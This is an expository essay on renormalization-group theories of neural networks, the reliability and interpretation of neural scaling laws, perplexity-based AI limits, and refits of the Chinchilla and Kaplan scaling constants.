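With 10 classes, 5 rules per symbol, three levels and groups of two symbols, each string has 8 symbols. There are 781,250 possible strings, but the formula puts the number of examples required at only about 1,250. Adding a fourth level doubles the string length and increases the number of possible strings to 305 billion, while the number of examples required rises to only about 6,250. In the experiments, the amount of data that deep convolutional networks needed grew as the formula predicts.

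The calculation explains how a network can learn such a task from a tiny fraction of the possible strings, the main puzzle in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023). But it applies to a less realistic grammar. Every rule in the random hierarchy model produces a group of the same length, so the boundaries between groups are always in the same places. In Part 1's grammars the lengths vary, and finding the boundaries is a large part of the difficulty.

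## The renormalization group applied to neural networks

A network that learns the random hierarchy model coarse-grains its input level by level. Several researchers have tried to apply the renormalization group to neural networks more directly. The renormalization group itself is easiest to follow on a line of spins, where the calculation is exact.

### Removing every second spin from a chain

The one-dimensional Ising model is a row of spins s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, each either +1 or −1. Only neighbours interact. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

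e^(K·s₁s₂) × e^(K·s₂s₃) × e^(K·s₃s₄) × …

where K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature. The larger K is, the more strongly neighbours tend to agree.

Suppose we want to know only about the odd-numbered spins. To remove s₂, we multiply the two factors that contain it and add the results for s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1:

e^(K(s₁ + s₃)) + e^(−K(s₁ + s₃))

The sum is 2 cosh 2K when s₁ and s₃ agree and 2 when they disagree. (The function cosh x is the average of e^x and e^−x.) A direct interaction of strength K′ between s₁ and s₃ would favour agreement by a factor of e^(2K′). The two descriptions match if e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, which is the same as

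tanh K′ = tanh² K

After we remove all the even-numbered spins, the remaining spins have exactly the same statistics as before and form a chain of the same kind, with a weaker interaction K′ in place of K. We then take the distance between neighbors in this new chain as the unit of length, which lets us compare K′ with K and repeat the step.

| Steps | Original spacings between survivors | tanh K | K |
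|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.762 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.580 | 0.662 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.336 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.113 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

At a fixed point, tanh K equals its own square, so it is either 0 or 1. At K = 0 the spins are independent, and at infinite K they all point the same way. Any chain with a finite K flows toward K = 0, however cold it is. For example, if K starts at 3, it falls to 2.65 after one step and 2.31 after two. The chain therefore has no critical temperature above absolute zero.

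Let t = 1 − tanh K measure the departure from perfect alignment. Each time the spacing doubles, t becomes 1 − (1 − t)², which is about 2t near the aligned fixed point, where t is small. Physicists write the growth factor for each doubling as 2^y. The departure is called relevant if y is positive, as it is here (y = 1), and irrelevant if y is negative.

On a square grid, removing spins creates new interactions between more distant ones, so the calculation needs approximations. The grid also has a fixed point of intermediate strength, and a grid with K = 0.4407 flows to it. The two relevant quantities there are the distance from the critical temperature, with y_t = 1, and an external magnetic field, with y_h = 1.875. The values of y_t and y_h determine the exponent β of the magnetization through β = (2 − y_h)/y_t, which gives the known value of 1/8 for a sheet of spins. In physics, the method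 therefore gives numbers that people can measure. Roberts and Yaida's flow from layer to layer also gives such numbers, but only for networks with random weights.

### Layers as coarse-graining steps

In *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2014), Mehta and Schwab proposed that a deep network renormalizes its data. The review *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020) calls the paper very influential.

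The mapping concerns restricted Boltzmann machines, which have visible units v that hold the data and hidden units h. Each unit is +1 or −1, and connections run only between visible and hidden units. The machine gives each joint state a probability proportional to e^(−E(v,h)), where the energy E depends on adjustable weights. Training is unsupervised (the data have no labels) and changes the weights until the machine generates visible states that resemble the data. Researchers build a deep network by using the hidden states of one machine as the data for the next. Present-day language models do not work this way.

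Kadanoff's variational renormalization also connects the original spins v to a smaller set of new spins h, through a function T(v, h). If H(v) is the energy of the original spins, the energy H′ of the new ones follows from

e^(−H′(h)) = Σ_v e^(T(v,h) − H(v))

For the procedure to be exact, T must satisfy the trace condition, which is

Σ_h e^(T(v,h)) = 1 for every v

The factor e^T is then the probability of choosing the new spins h when the original ones are v.

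Mehta and Schwab let H(v) describe the data and set

T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h)

Substituting this into the formula for H′ cancels H(v) and leaves Σ_v e^(−E(v,h)), which is proportional to the probability of h in the Boltzmann machine. The hidden units therefore have the same distribution as the renormalized spins.

This substitution is the whole proof, and it works for any energy function E. The renormalization is exact only if the trace condition holds, which requires the machine to reproduce the distribution of the data perfectly. When it does not, the two procedures also have different objectives. Kadanoff's minimizes the error in the free energy, a single number that summarizes the whole system, while training minimizes a measure of the difference between two distributions.

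An exact match doesn't guarantee useful features either. A more general Boltzmann machine could have visible units that model the data perfectly by themselves and hidden units that are coin flips. It would satisfy the trace condition, but its hidden units would contain no information about the data.

Mehta and Schwab's first example was the one-dimensional chain, for which they set the weights by hand so that each layer removes every second spin. In the second, they trained a network with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on simulated states of a 40-by-40 square grid of spins, slightly above the critical temperature. A penalty pushed most weights toward zero, but the network had no built-in information about which spins were neighbours. After training, each hidden unit depended on a compact patch of the grid, and the patches were larger in higher layers. The network could reconstruct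 the broad pattern of the original spins from the 25 top units.

This looks much like replacing blocks of spins with single ones, but Mehta and Schwab did not extract a critical exponent from it. The patches may also have a simpler cause. Nearby spins are the most strongly correlated, so compact patches make good use of a limited number of connections whether or not the network is renormalizing anything.

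### The dispute over the mapping

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) challenged the connection between the renormalization group and deep learning in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* An early version of their paper included a counterexample in which the hidden spins preserve the free energy but the visible spins have the wrong distribution.

The free energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(−H) over all states, and different systems can have the same free energy. For example, e^(−H) could be 3 for "up" and 1 for "down" for one spin, and 2 for each state for another. Both sums are 4, but the first spin points up 75% of the time and the second 50%.

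Schwab and Mehta (2016) replied in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"* They agreed that preserving the free energy is not enough, and noted that Kadanoff and his co-workers had known this in 1976. The trace condition is stronger, and the counterexample violates it. They also acknowledged that a misprint in their 2014 paper had made the two conditions appear equivalent.

The reply successfully defends the mapping against the counterexample, but it also makes the mapping depend on a condition that real trained machines do not meet exactly. For this reason, Chung and Kao (2020) conclude in *Neural Monte Carlo Renormalization Group* that the mapping is not a proper renormalization.

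Lin and colleagues have another objection, which the reply doesn't address. Renormalization keeps large-scale features because physicists have decided to predict large-scale behaviour. For example, to predict whether a liquid will burn someone's finger, they need to know its temperature but not the positions of its molecules. Lin and colleagues therefore compare renormalization to supervised learning, in which someone specifies what to predict.

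They illustrate this with imaginary classes of images. The probability of an image depends on a parameter y₀ that multiplies the squared brightness, another, y₁, for the brightness gradient, and further parameters y₂, y₃ and so on for finer variations. Replacing each block of 2 × 2 pixels with its average multiplies y₀ by 4, leaves y₁ unchanged, and divides y₂ by 4 and y₃ by 16. After three rounds, y₂ is 64 times smaller. Coarse-graining therefore removes the information a classifier needs if the classes differ only in y₂, but not if they differ in y₀ or y₁.

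Koch-Janusz and Ringel proposed that a coarse spin should contain as much information as possible about its distant surroundings, a criterion that needs no labels. According to *Machine Learning for Condensed Matter Physics* (2020), they also found that the analogy between renormalization and deep learning did not readily lead to good practical methods.

Chung and Kao found a more practical method. They trained a restricted Boltzmann machine on simulated Ising spins but used only its rule for choosing hidden units given the visible ones. The probabilities in such a rule always add up to 1, so the trace condition holds automatically. They applied the rule to the simulated spins, measured the exponents, and compared them with those from the majority rule, where each block takes the direction of most of its spins.

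| Exponent | Majority rule | Learned rule | Accepted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid, y_t, after one step | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Square grid, y_h, after one step | 1.880 | 1.894 | 1.875 |
| Cubic grid, y_t, after four steps | 1.563 | 1.587 | 1.587 |
| Cubic grid, y_h, after four steps | 2.476 | 2.485 | 2.482 |

The learned rule was more accurate than the majority rule, except for y_h on the square grid. The results for the cubic grid come from the smallest of three filter sizes, which gave the most accurate y_t. The two larger filters gave y_t values of 1.558 and 1.551, slightly less accurate than the majority rule's, but their y_h values were a little closer to the accepted one than the smallest filter's. On a very small grid, the learned rule also reached the maximum of Koch-Janusz and Ringel's criterion.

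Anyone can check these numbers, but they describe magnets. The network is a tool for renormalizing the magnet, and its success is not evidence that image classifiers or language models renormalize their data. As a theory of deep learning, the idea that layers coarse-grain their input has so far provided a shared vocabulary but no prediction of a network's error.

### Patterns that a network cannot learn

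In *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024), Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel coarse-grain the function that a network computes rather than its input. They work in the infinite-width limit with lazy training.

Any function of the input is a weighted sum of patterns called modes, which depend on the network's architecture and the data. Each mode k has an eigenvalue λ_k, the variance of its coefficient across random networks. Modes with large eigenvalues are easier to learn. In a polynomial example from *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), the modes with large eigenvalues are the low-degree polynomials, so the fit first explains as much as it can with simple curves.

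Let D be the number of training examples and σ² the ridge, which is the variance of the noise that the method assumes in the labels. A larger ridge makes the fit follow individual labels less closely. When σ² is large, the network learns on average this fraction of mode k:

λ_k / (λ_k + σ²/D)

If σ²/D is 0.01, the network learns 99% of a mode with an eigenvalue of 1, half of a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.01, and 1% of a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.0001. Modes with eigenvalues far below the threshold σ²/D are effectively unlearnable.

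These weak modes still affect the others. The training data hardly constrain them, so they keep fluctuating with nearly their original variance. At each training point they add a random amount to the output, and the learnable modes have to fit the labels despite it. The effect is the same as extra noise in the labels. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues remove the weak modes a few at a time, starting with the weakest, and find that each removal raises the ridge by the eigenvalues removed:

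new σ² = old σ² + sum of the removed λ_k

Suppose that σ² = 0.05, D = 100, and 1,000 modes each have an eigenvalue of 0.0001. Removing them raises σ² to 0.15 and the threshold from 0.0005 to 0.0015. For a stronger mode with an eigenvalue of 0.001, the learned fraction drops from 67% to 40%.

The extra ridge also acts as regularization, making the learnable modes less likely to fit chance features of the training set. In the lecture slides *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language*, Ringel (2025) uses this to explain why networks with far more modes than examples need not overfit badly. Many weak modes together can produce a ridge even when σ² starts at zero.

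Howard, Jefferson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier theories found a similar effective ridge without the renormalization group. They also recover known scaling exponents. Suppose λ_k and the squared coefficients of the target function both fall as k^−(1+a). With a fixed ridge, the number of learnable modes grows as D^(1/(1+a)), and the loss from the remaining modes falls as D^(−α_D), with α_D = a/(1+a). With noiseless labels, the ridge comes entirely from the removed modes, so the number of learnable modes grows in proportion to D, and α_D = a. For a = 0.5, the two exponents are 0.33 and 0.5. The second exponent comes from a rough argument at the edge of where the approximation is valid.

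Their new prediction arises when the modes depend on one another. The added noise is then stronger for some inputs than others, so the ridge varies with the input. They tested this with a single Gaussian input x and a model with two modes, x and x² − 1. The target was x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x, which has no overlap with either mode, so the standard theory predicts an average output of zero.

Removing the mode x² − 1 adds noise in proportion to (x² − 1)². This is 0 at x = 1 but 64 at x = 3, so points far from the centre count for less. With the new weighting, the target now overlaps with x, and the predicted output is a line with a small negative slope. For σ² = 400 and an eigenvalue of 0.1 for the removed mode, the slope is at most 0.03 in size. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues found the predicted effect when they averaged fits to many random sets of 100 points.

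This use of the renormalization group therefore gives a number that an alternative theory gets wrong, though the effect is small and the model is far simpler than a working network. The method also omits the rescaling step, which in the Ising chain makes it possible to compare the system before and after coarse-graining, and so to find fixed points and decide what is relevant.

### Universality in the flow

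*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) adds the rescaling. The network is close to the infinite-width limit and trains with noise until its statistics stop changing. The eigenvalues λ_k fall as k^−(1+a), and the squared coefficients of the target fall as k^−(1+b). A further term of strength U, which involves the fourth power of the error, makes the network slightly non-Gaussian. This term can represent finite width or a change in the training loss.

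One renormalization step removes the half of the modes with the highest labels k, which have the smallest eigenvalues. It then doubles the labels of the remaining modes so that they fill the original range. This multiplies D/σ² by 2^(1+a), so the ratio is relevant, meaning that it grows with each step.

The growth of U is harder to define. An interaction in a magnet normally has a single exponent y. But in this model the modes are discrete and the interaction connects all of them, so U grows at different rates in different parts of the calculation. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore give U a range of exponents, which they call a scaling interval. In the simplest case, b = 1 + a, the interval runs from 1 + 2a to 2 + 2a. For a = 0.2, each step multiplies the effect of U by between 2.6 and 5.3, so U is relevant too.

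The flow stops when it reaches the first learnable mode. With more data, more modes are learnable, so the flow stops earlier and U grows less. Networks in this class that start with different values of U therefore become more alike as D increases, and all approach the infinite-width Gaussian theory. This is the universality that Peraza Coppola and colleagues find.

It also affects the scaling law. The average misfit contributes a loss that falls with exponent b/(1 + a), and the random variation between trained networks contributes one that falls with exponent a/(1 + a). The corrections due to U fall faster. For a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the two main exponents are 0.25 and 0.167, so α_D approaches 0.167 as D grows. The slowest-falling correction has exponent 0.333. It shrinks only as D^−0.167 relative to the leading term, so reducing its relative size tenfold takes a million times as much data.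 An exponent fitted over a smaller range could therefore differ noticeably from the large-D value.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues simulated the case a = 0.2, b = 0.3 and U = 0.05. The flow predicted the remaining error in each mode better than the Gaussian theory or a simple first-order correction. Most of the discrepancy was near the boundary between learnable and unlearnable modes.

They also used the flow to adjust training settings. Halving D from 1,000 to 500 increased the error with the other settings fixed. Without U, halving σ² as well would compensate, because only the ratio D/σ² matters. With U, the flow equations gave corrected values of σ² and U, and the two systems' errors in their shared modes then agreed closely.

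The theory makes quantitative predictions, but these tests used chosen values of a and b rather than values measured from a real dataset. The theory requires a large ridge and a small U, and it ignores a six-way interaction that the flow generates. The flow equations change with scale, so they have no ordinary fixed point of intermediate strength like the one that gives magnets their critical exponents. The scaling exponents depend on a and b, unlike in theories that predict the same exponent for all data.

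Another restriction is that the network learns features only weakly. In an example from Ringel's slides, the target depends on a single direction in a d-dimensional input space, partly through a cubic term. A lazy network needs on the order of d³ examples to learn that term. A network that learns features can find the direction from the simpler linear part and then needs far fewer examples. Ringel lists scaling laws for networks that learn features as an open problem.

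## The objection that curve-fitting is mistaken for understanding

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, but nobody could explain why the loss took that value. Critics of the physics-style approach argue that its practitioners too easily mistake this kind of predictive success for understanding.

### Kepler's law and the Titius–Bode rule

A formula can predict well and explain nothing. In 1766 Johann Titius noticed a pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, which Johann Bode made popular a few years later. In units of the Earth's distance, the rule is

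distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^k

with k = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury does not fit the doubling, so the rule drops the second term for it.

| Body | Rule | Actual distance | Year of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | ancient |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | ancient |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | – |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | ancient |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1801 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | ancient |
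| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.54 | ancient |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | 1781 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | 1846 |

Uranus and Ceres, unknown when Titius wrote, were later found close to the distances the Titius–Bode rule predicted, but Neptune was not. Kepler's third law, by contrast, correctly gives Neptune a period of 165 years. Astronomers found Neptune because Urbain Le Verrier had used Newton's theory to work out what unseen body was disturbing Uranus. He started from the Titius–Bode distance and calculated an orbit that was much too large, but the direction he gave was right to within a degree.

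The Titius–Bode rule made two successful predictions before it failed. A successful forecast of GPT-4's loss is the same kind of evidence, so it can't show whether a scaling law reflects an underlying mechanism or only fits the data.

Defenders reply that many laws began as bare fits and acquired a derivation later. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for four wavelengths of light from hydrogen:

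wavelength = 364.6 nanometres × m²/(m² − 4), with m = 3, 4, 5 and 6

Balmer had no physical reason for his formula, and until 1913 it seemed no better justified than Titius's. That year Niels Bohr derived it from a model of the atom and calculated its constant from independent measurements of the electron's charge and mass and of Planck's constant. His result was about 6% off, within the uncertainty of those measurements.

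This history shows only that a missing derivation doesn't make a regularity accidental. People also remember the fits that survived better than the ones that failed. The range of cases a regularity covers is better evidence that it isn't accidental. Kepler found that Jupiter's moons obey his third law, decades before Newton explained it. Titius's rule had three adjustable numbers and an exception for Mercury, with only six planets to fit. Power laws for the loss have turned up in text, speech, images, chess records and particle collisions, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the exponents differ, so the repetition supports the form of the law more than any particular exponent.

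### Many mechanisms behind one power law

A power law may be no accident and still reveal little about its cause. Suppose the reducible loss is the sum of many separate errors, each of which shrinks as e^(−rD) when the number of training tokens D grows. Each error has its own rate r. If the number of errors with rate r is proportional to r^(α−1), adding them all up gives

∫ r^(α−1) e^(−rD) dr = constant × 1/D^α

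where the integral runs from zero to infinity. The errors could be missing facts, unlearned rules of grammar or fine details of images, and the calculation would be the same. A good fit to the total cannot tell these apart.

The ambiguity can arise even within one theory. In the calculation by Howard, Jefferson and colleagues, the parameter *a* describes how quickly the weaker patterns in the data fade. The exponent α_D is *a*/(1 + *a*) if the labels are noisy and *a* if they are clean. An exponent of 0.33 could mean noisy labels with *a* = 0.5 or clean labels with *a* = 0.33. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) warns more generally that one observation in deep learning may fit several incompatible idealizations, and that a scaling law can summarize behaviour without a full causal mechanism.

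An exponent can still rule out theories. Measurements of the critical exponent β near 1/3 counted against van der Waals's theory, which predicted 1/2. Physicists may even welcome a law that doesn't depend on the mechanism, as they did when fluids and magnets turned out to share the same β. But the renormalization group showed which details don't affect that exponent and why. Without a similar derivation for networks, the claim that the mechanism doesn't matter is only a guess.

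The best reply is that rival explanations usually predict different results when the experiment changes. An α_D of 0.33 could come from noisy labels with a = 0.5 or clean labels with a = 0.33. In the first case, cleaning the labels should raise α_D to 0.5. In the second, adding noise should lower it to 0.25. Measuring a second curve after changing the label noise might therefore distinguish the two accounts.

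### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

People rarely care about the loss for its own sake. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates two claims that supporters of scaling tend to conflate. The weak scaling hypothesis is that test loss falls as a power of training compute. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls.

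They consider the weak hypothesis easy to falsify, since the loss could simply stop falling as compute increases. They also find it uninteresting, because the power law would hardly matter if the loss had no connection with ability. The strong hypothesis is very important, but they argue that nobody can falsify it as it stands, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If one fails to appear, a supporter can always say that the next model will have it.

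An idea they call the compression hypothesis connects the two. A model that predicts unseen text well must have found a compact summary of the regularities in its training text, and supporters suppose that this summary amounts to a simulation of whatever produced the text. There is some evidence for this. For instance, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello forms an internal representation of the board and uses it to choose moves. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think the general claim still needs testing.

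The sudden appearance of an ability may also be a product of how it is scored, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time, independently of the others, produces a correct answer 0.6% of the time. At 80% per token, it does so 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. The score seems to jump even though per-token accuracy improves steadily.

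Even with better scoring, nobody would have a good theory of what the tests measure in a machine. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, so psychologists can treat the tests as measures of a common ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin see no comparable justification for doing so with language models. They recommend using several metrics and registering predictions before the experiment.

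Their case against the strong hypothesis is convincing, but they treat the weak one too hastily. It is harder to falsify than they suggest once the formula includes an irreducible loss E, because unless researchers fix E in advance, a larger value can account for a curve that flattens early. A coarse law can also be useful before anyone explains it, and "uninteresting" is hard to reconcile with their own observation that engineers use scaling laws to choose designs on small models and to divide a compute budget. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues designed with the help of such laws, beat the larger Gopher on exam questions as well as on loss.

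### Perplexity as a limit on AI

The link between loss and ability became a policy question in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Pachocki describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, a view close to the compression hypothesis.

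OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly backed the idea (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

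OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. They range from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be. This is a current version of the strong scaling hypothesis. The stated range makes it a little easier to test, but "transformative" is vague. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

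In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. But the published figures leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success. Faisal (2026) gives the supporting numbers in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

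| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* warns against comparing them with the public index, because Anthropic added its own tests. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

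He also argues that developers could easily game the measure, and that limiting pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an extreme example of gaming, in which a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, whatever else it can do.

Even honest scores are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models each have a total loss of 200 on a passage, but one splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8.

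Ivanov corrected for this in a study of 19 reasoning models with published weights. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in their capability scores. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best open models of the period (with a plausible range of 35 to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

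Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the loss has remained useful as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. On MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so later models had little room to improve.

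Kaplan's figures don't contradict the scaling laws either, because they compare models with similar pretraining but different training afterwards, which the laws never covered. The figures do refute the claim that the loss alone ranks models by ability.

### The words "law" and "physics"

Another complaint is about the words "law" and "physics". A law in physics often has constants that are the same for everyone who measures them, and calling a subject "physics" suggests that its theories have been tested. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, but within two years Hoffmann and colleagues had substantially revised one of the exponents. Allen-Zhu's series seeks universal laws largely from small models trained on artificial text. Someone who doesn't know these details may expect a trend to continue because it is called a law, and may invest or regulate accordingly.

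Physicists use the word "law" more loosely than this complaint implies. Hooke's law fails for an overstretched spring and Ohm's law for a diode, and astronomers still call the Titius–Bode rule "Bode's law". The proponents also demand more than their paper titles suggest. Simon and colleagues want every interim assumption explained eventually, and Liu thinks the field has only reached the stage of Tycho Brahe. The critics have a stronger case against Liu's looser standard for an explanation.

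Outsiders can still misread a title. Zhao's simple precaution is to label each statement as a theorem, a proof sketch, an empirical law or an open question.

### Tests of an explanation

The Titius–Bode rule fitted well for 80 years, so a close fit can't be the test. Four others are harder to pass by luck.

One way to show that a formula is more than a fitted curve is to derive its constant from an independent measurement, as Bohr did for Balmer's formula. The stability limit on sharpness, 2/η, meets this standard because it follows from the learning rate η alone. A scaling law would meet it if its exponent could be calculated from a measured property of the text, and a few recent theories attempt this.

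A theory can also predict a new phenomenon, rather than just extend a fitted curve as the prediction of GPT-4's loss did. Astronomers used Newton's theory this way when they predicted Neptune from irregularities in the motion of Uranus. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues provide a small example, since their theory predicted a sloping line where the standard theory predicted zero.

A third test is whether the theory has a known limit of validity, stated before it fails. The ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high density, and perturbation theory becomes inaccurate when the ratio of depth to width, ℓ/n, is large. Lavie and colleagues associate scaling laws with an idealized limit of unlimited parameters, data and compute, and say that shortages in real physics experiments break its assumptions, but they give no general figure for where this happens. Changes of method are another limit, because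 a law fitted to one training method cannot be used to forecast when someone will invent a better one. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

The last test is whether a theory correctly predicts the effect of an intervention. When Cohen and colleagues lowered the learning rate partway through training, the sharpness rose to the new limit, as the stability calculation predicts. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula passed a similar test when Chinchilla, trained with the same compute as Gopher but with fewer parameters and more data, outperformed it. But the formula does not predict what reinforcement learning will add.

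## How reliable the fitted scaling laws are

The constants in a scaling law are measurements, so they have errors. Some of the error comes from noise in the training runs. The rest comes from researchers' decisions about which formula to fit, which models to train, which parameters to count and how to search for the best-fitting constants.

### Leaving out the irreducible loss

Suppose that Hoffmann's formula is exactly right and that data are unlimited, so the data term vanishes:

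L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34

The loss is then 2.46 at 10^8 parameters, 2.04 at 10^9 and 1.85 at 10^10. Reading the slope from a log-log plot without subtracting the constant 1.69 gives an exponent of 0.08 between the first two points and 0.04 between the last two, while the true exponent is 0.34. Subtracting a slightly wrong constant also distorts the exponent.

| Constant subtracted | Exponent, 10^8 to 10^9 | Exponent, 10^9 to 10^10 |
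|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 1.60 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.75 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

These losses contain no noise, yet an error of less than 4% in E changes the last exponent by a third. The same thing happens with real models. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fits the losses of six models from Pythia, a public family of language models. Leaving out the constant nearly halved the exponent and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger.

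### Refitting Hoffmann's data

Hoffmann and colleagues did include E, but their formula gave a different split of compute from their two other methods. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI looked for the reason. They recovered the data from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot to within about 0.01, and refitted the formula to 240 models.

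| | Hoffmann, as printed | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α_N | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| α_D | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Best N grows as | C^0.45 | C^0.51 |
| Best split of Gopher's compute | 32 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens | 72 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |

The optimum predicted by the refitted formula almost exactly matches Chinchilla, which DeepMind built with 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula also agrees with the other two methods, which gave optimal model sizes proportional to C^0.50 and C^0.49.

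Two mistakes account for the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their data points instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early, as one of them later confirmed. They also rounded α_D from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by 13% at 10^11 tokens. The early stop also produced a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of the best model size, which is so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs. The refit's range is about 50 times wider. The refitted value of B is especially uncertain, with a standard error of 1,293, because a small change in α_D can offset a large change in B.

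The practical advice has proved more reliable than the fitted constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the advice still holds under various perturbations of the original analysis.

One of the other two methods fits a parabola to the losses of different-sized models at a fixed compute budget and takes the lowest point as the best size. The true curve is lopsided unless α_N equals α_D, so the parabola's lowest point is slightly off. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, applied the method to noise-free losses calculated from Hoffmann's formula. The method gave the right exponent but put the best number of tokens about 5% too low at every budget.

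Results can be worse in real experiments, because the sizes tested are often not centred on the best one. For Meta's Llama 3, fitting parabolas gave a recommended token count about 60% higher than fitting the formula directly. But the minimum is so flat that Czech and colleagues estimate the waste at only 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

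Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, far from Hoffmann's C^0.50. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the gap to how the two groups counted parameters. A language model contains an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of N. If N′ is the count without it, the models in Hoffmann's study roughly follow

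N = N′ + 47,491 × N′^(1/3)

| N′ | N | Share in the embedding table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.7 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 20 million | 51% |
| 100 million | 122 million | 18% |
| 1 billion | 1.05 billion | 5% |

Between the first two rows, N′ grows tenfold but N only 3.5-fold, so among small models the best size appears to grow much faster by Kaplan's count than by Hoffmann's. Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's formula over the range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used, using Kaplan's way of counting parameters and compute. The exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted the embedding table and 0.74 when they left it out.

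Without the embedding table, the relationship is not strictly a power law, though it resembles one over a limited range. The cleaner trend that Kaplan and colleagues saw when they excluded the table therefore does not prove that they defined N well.

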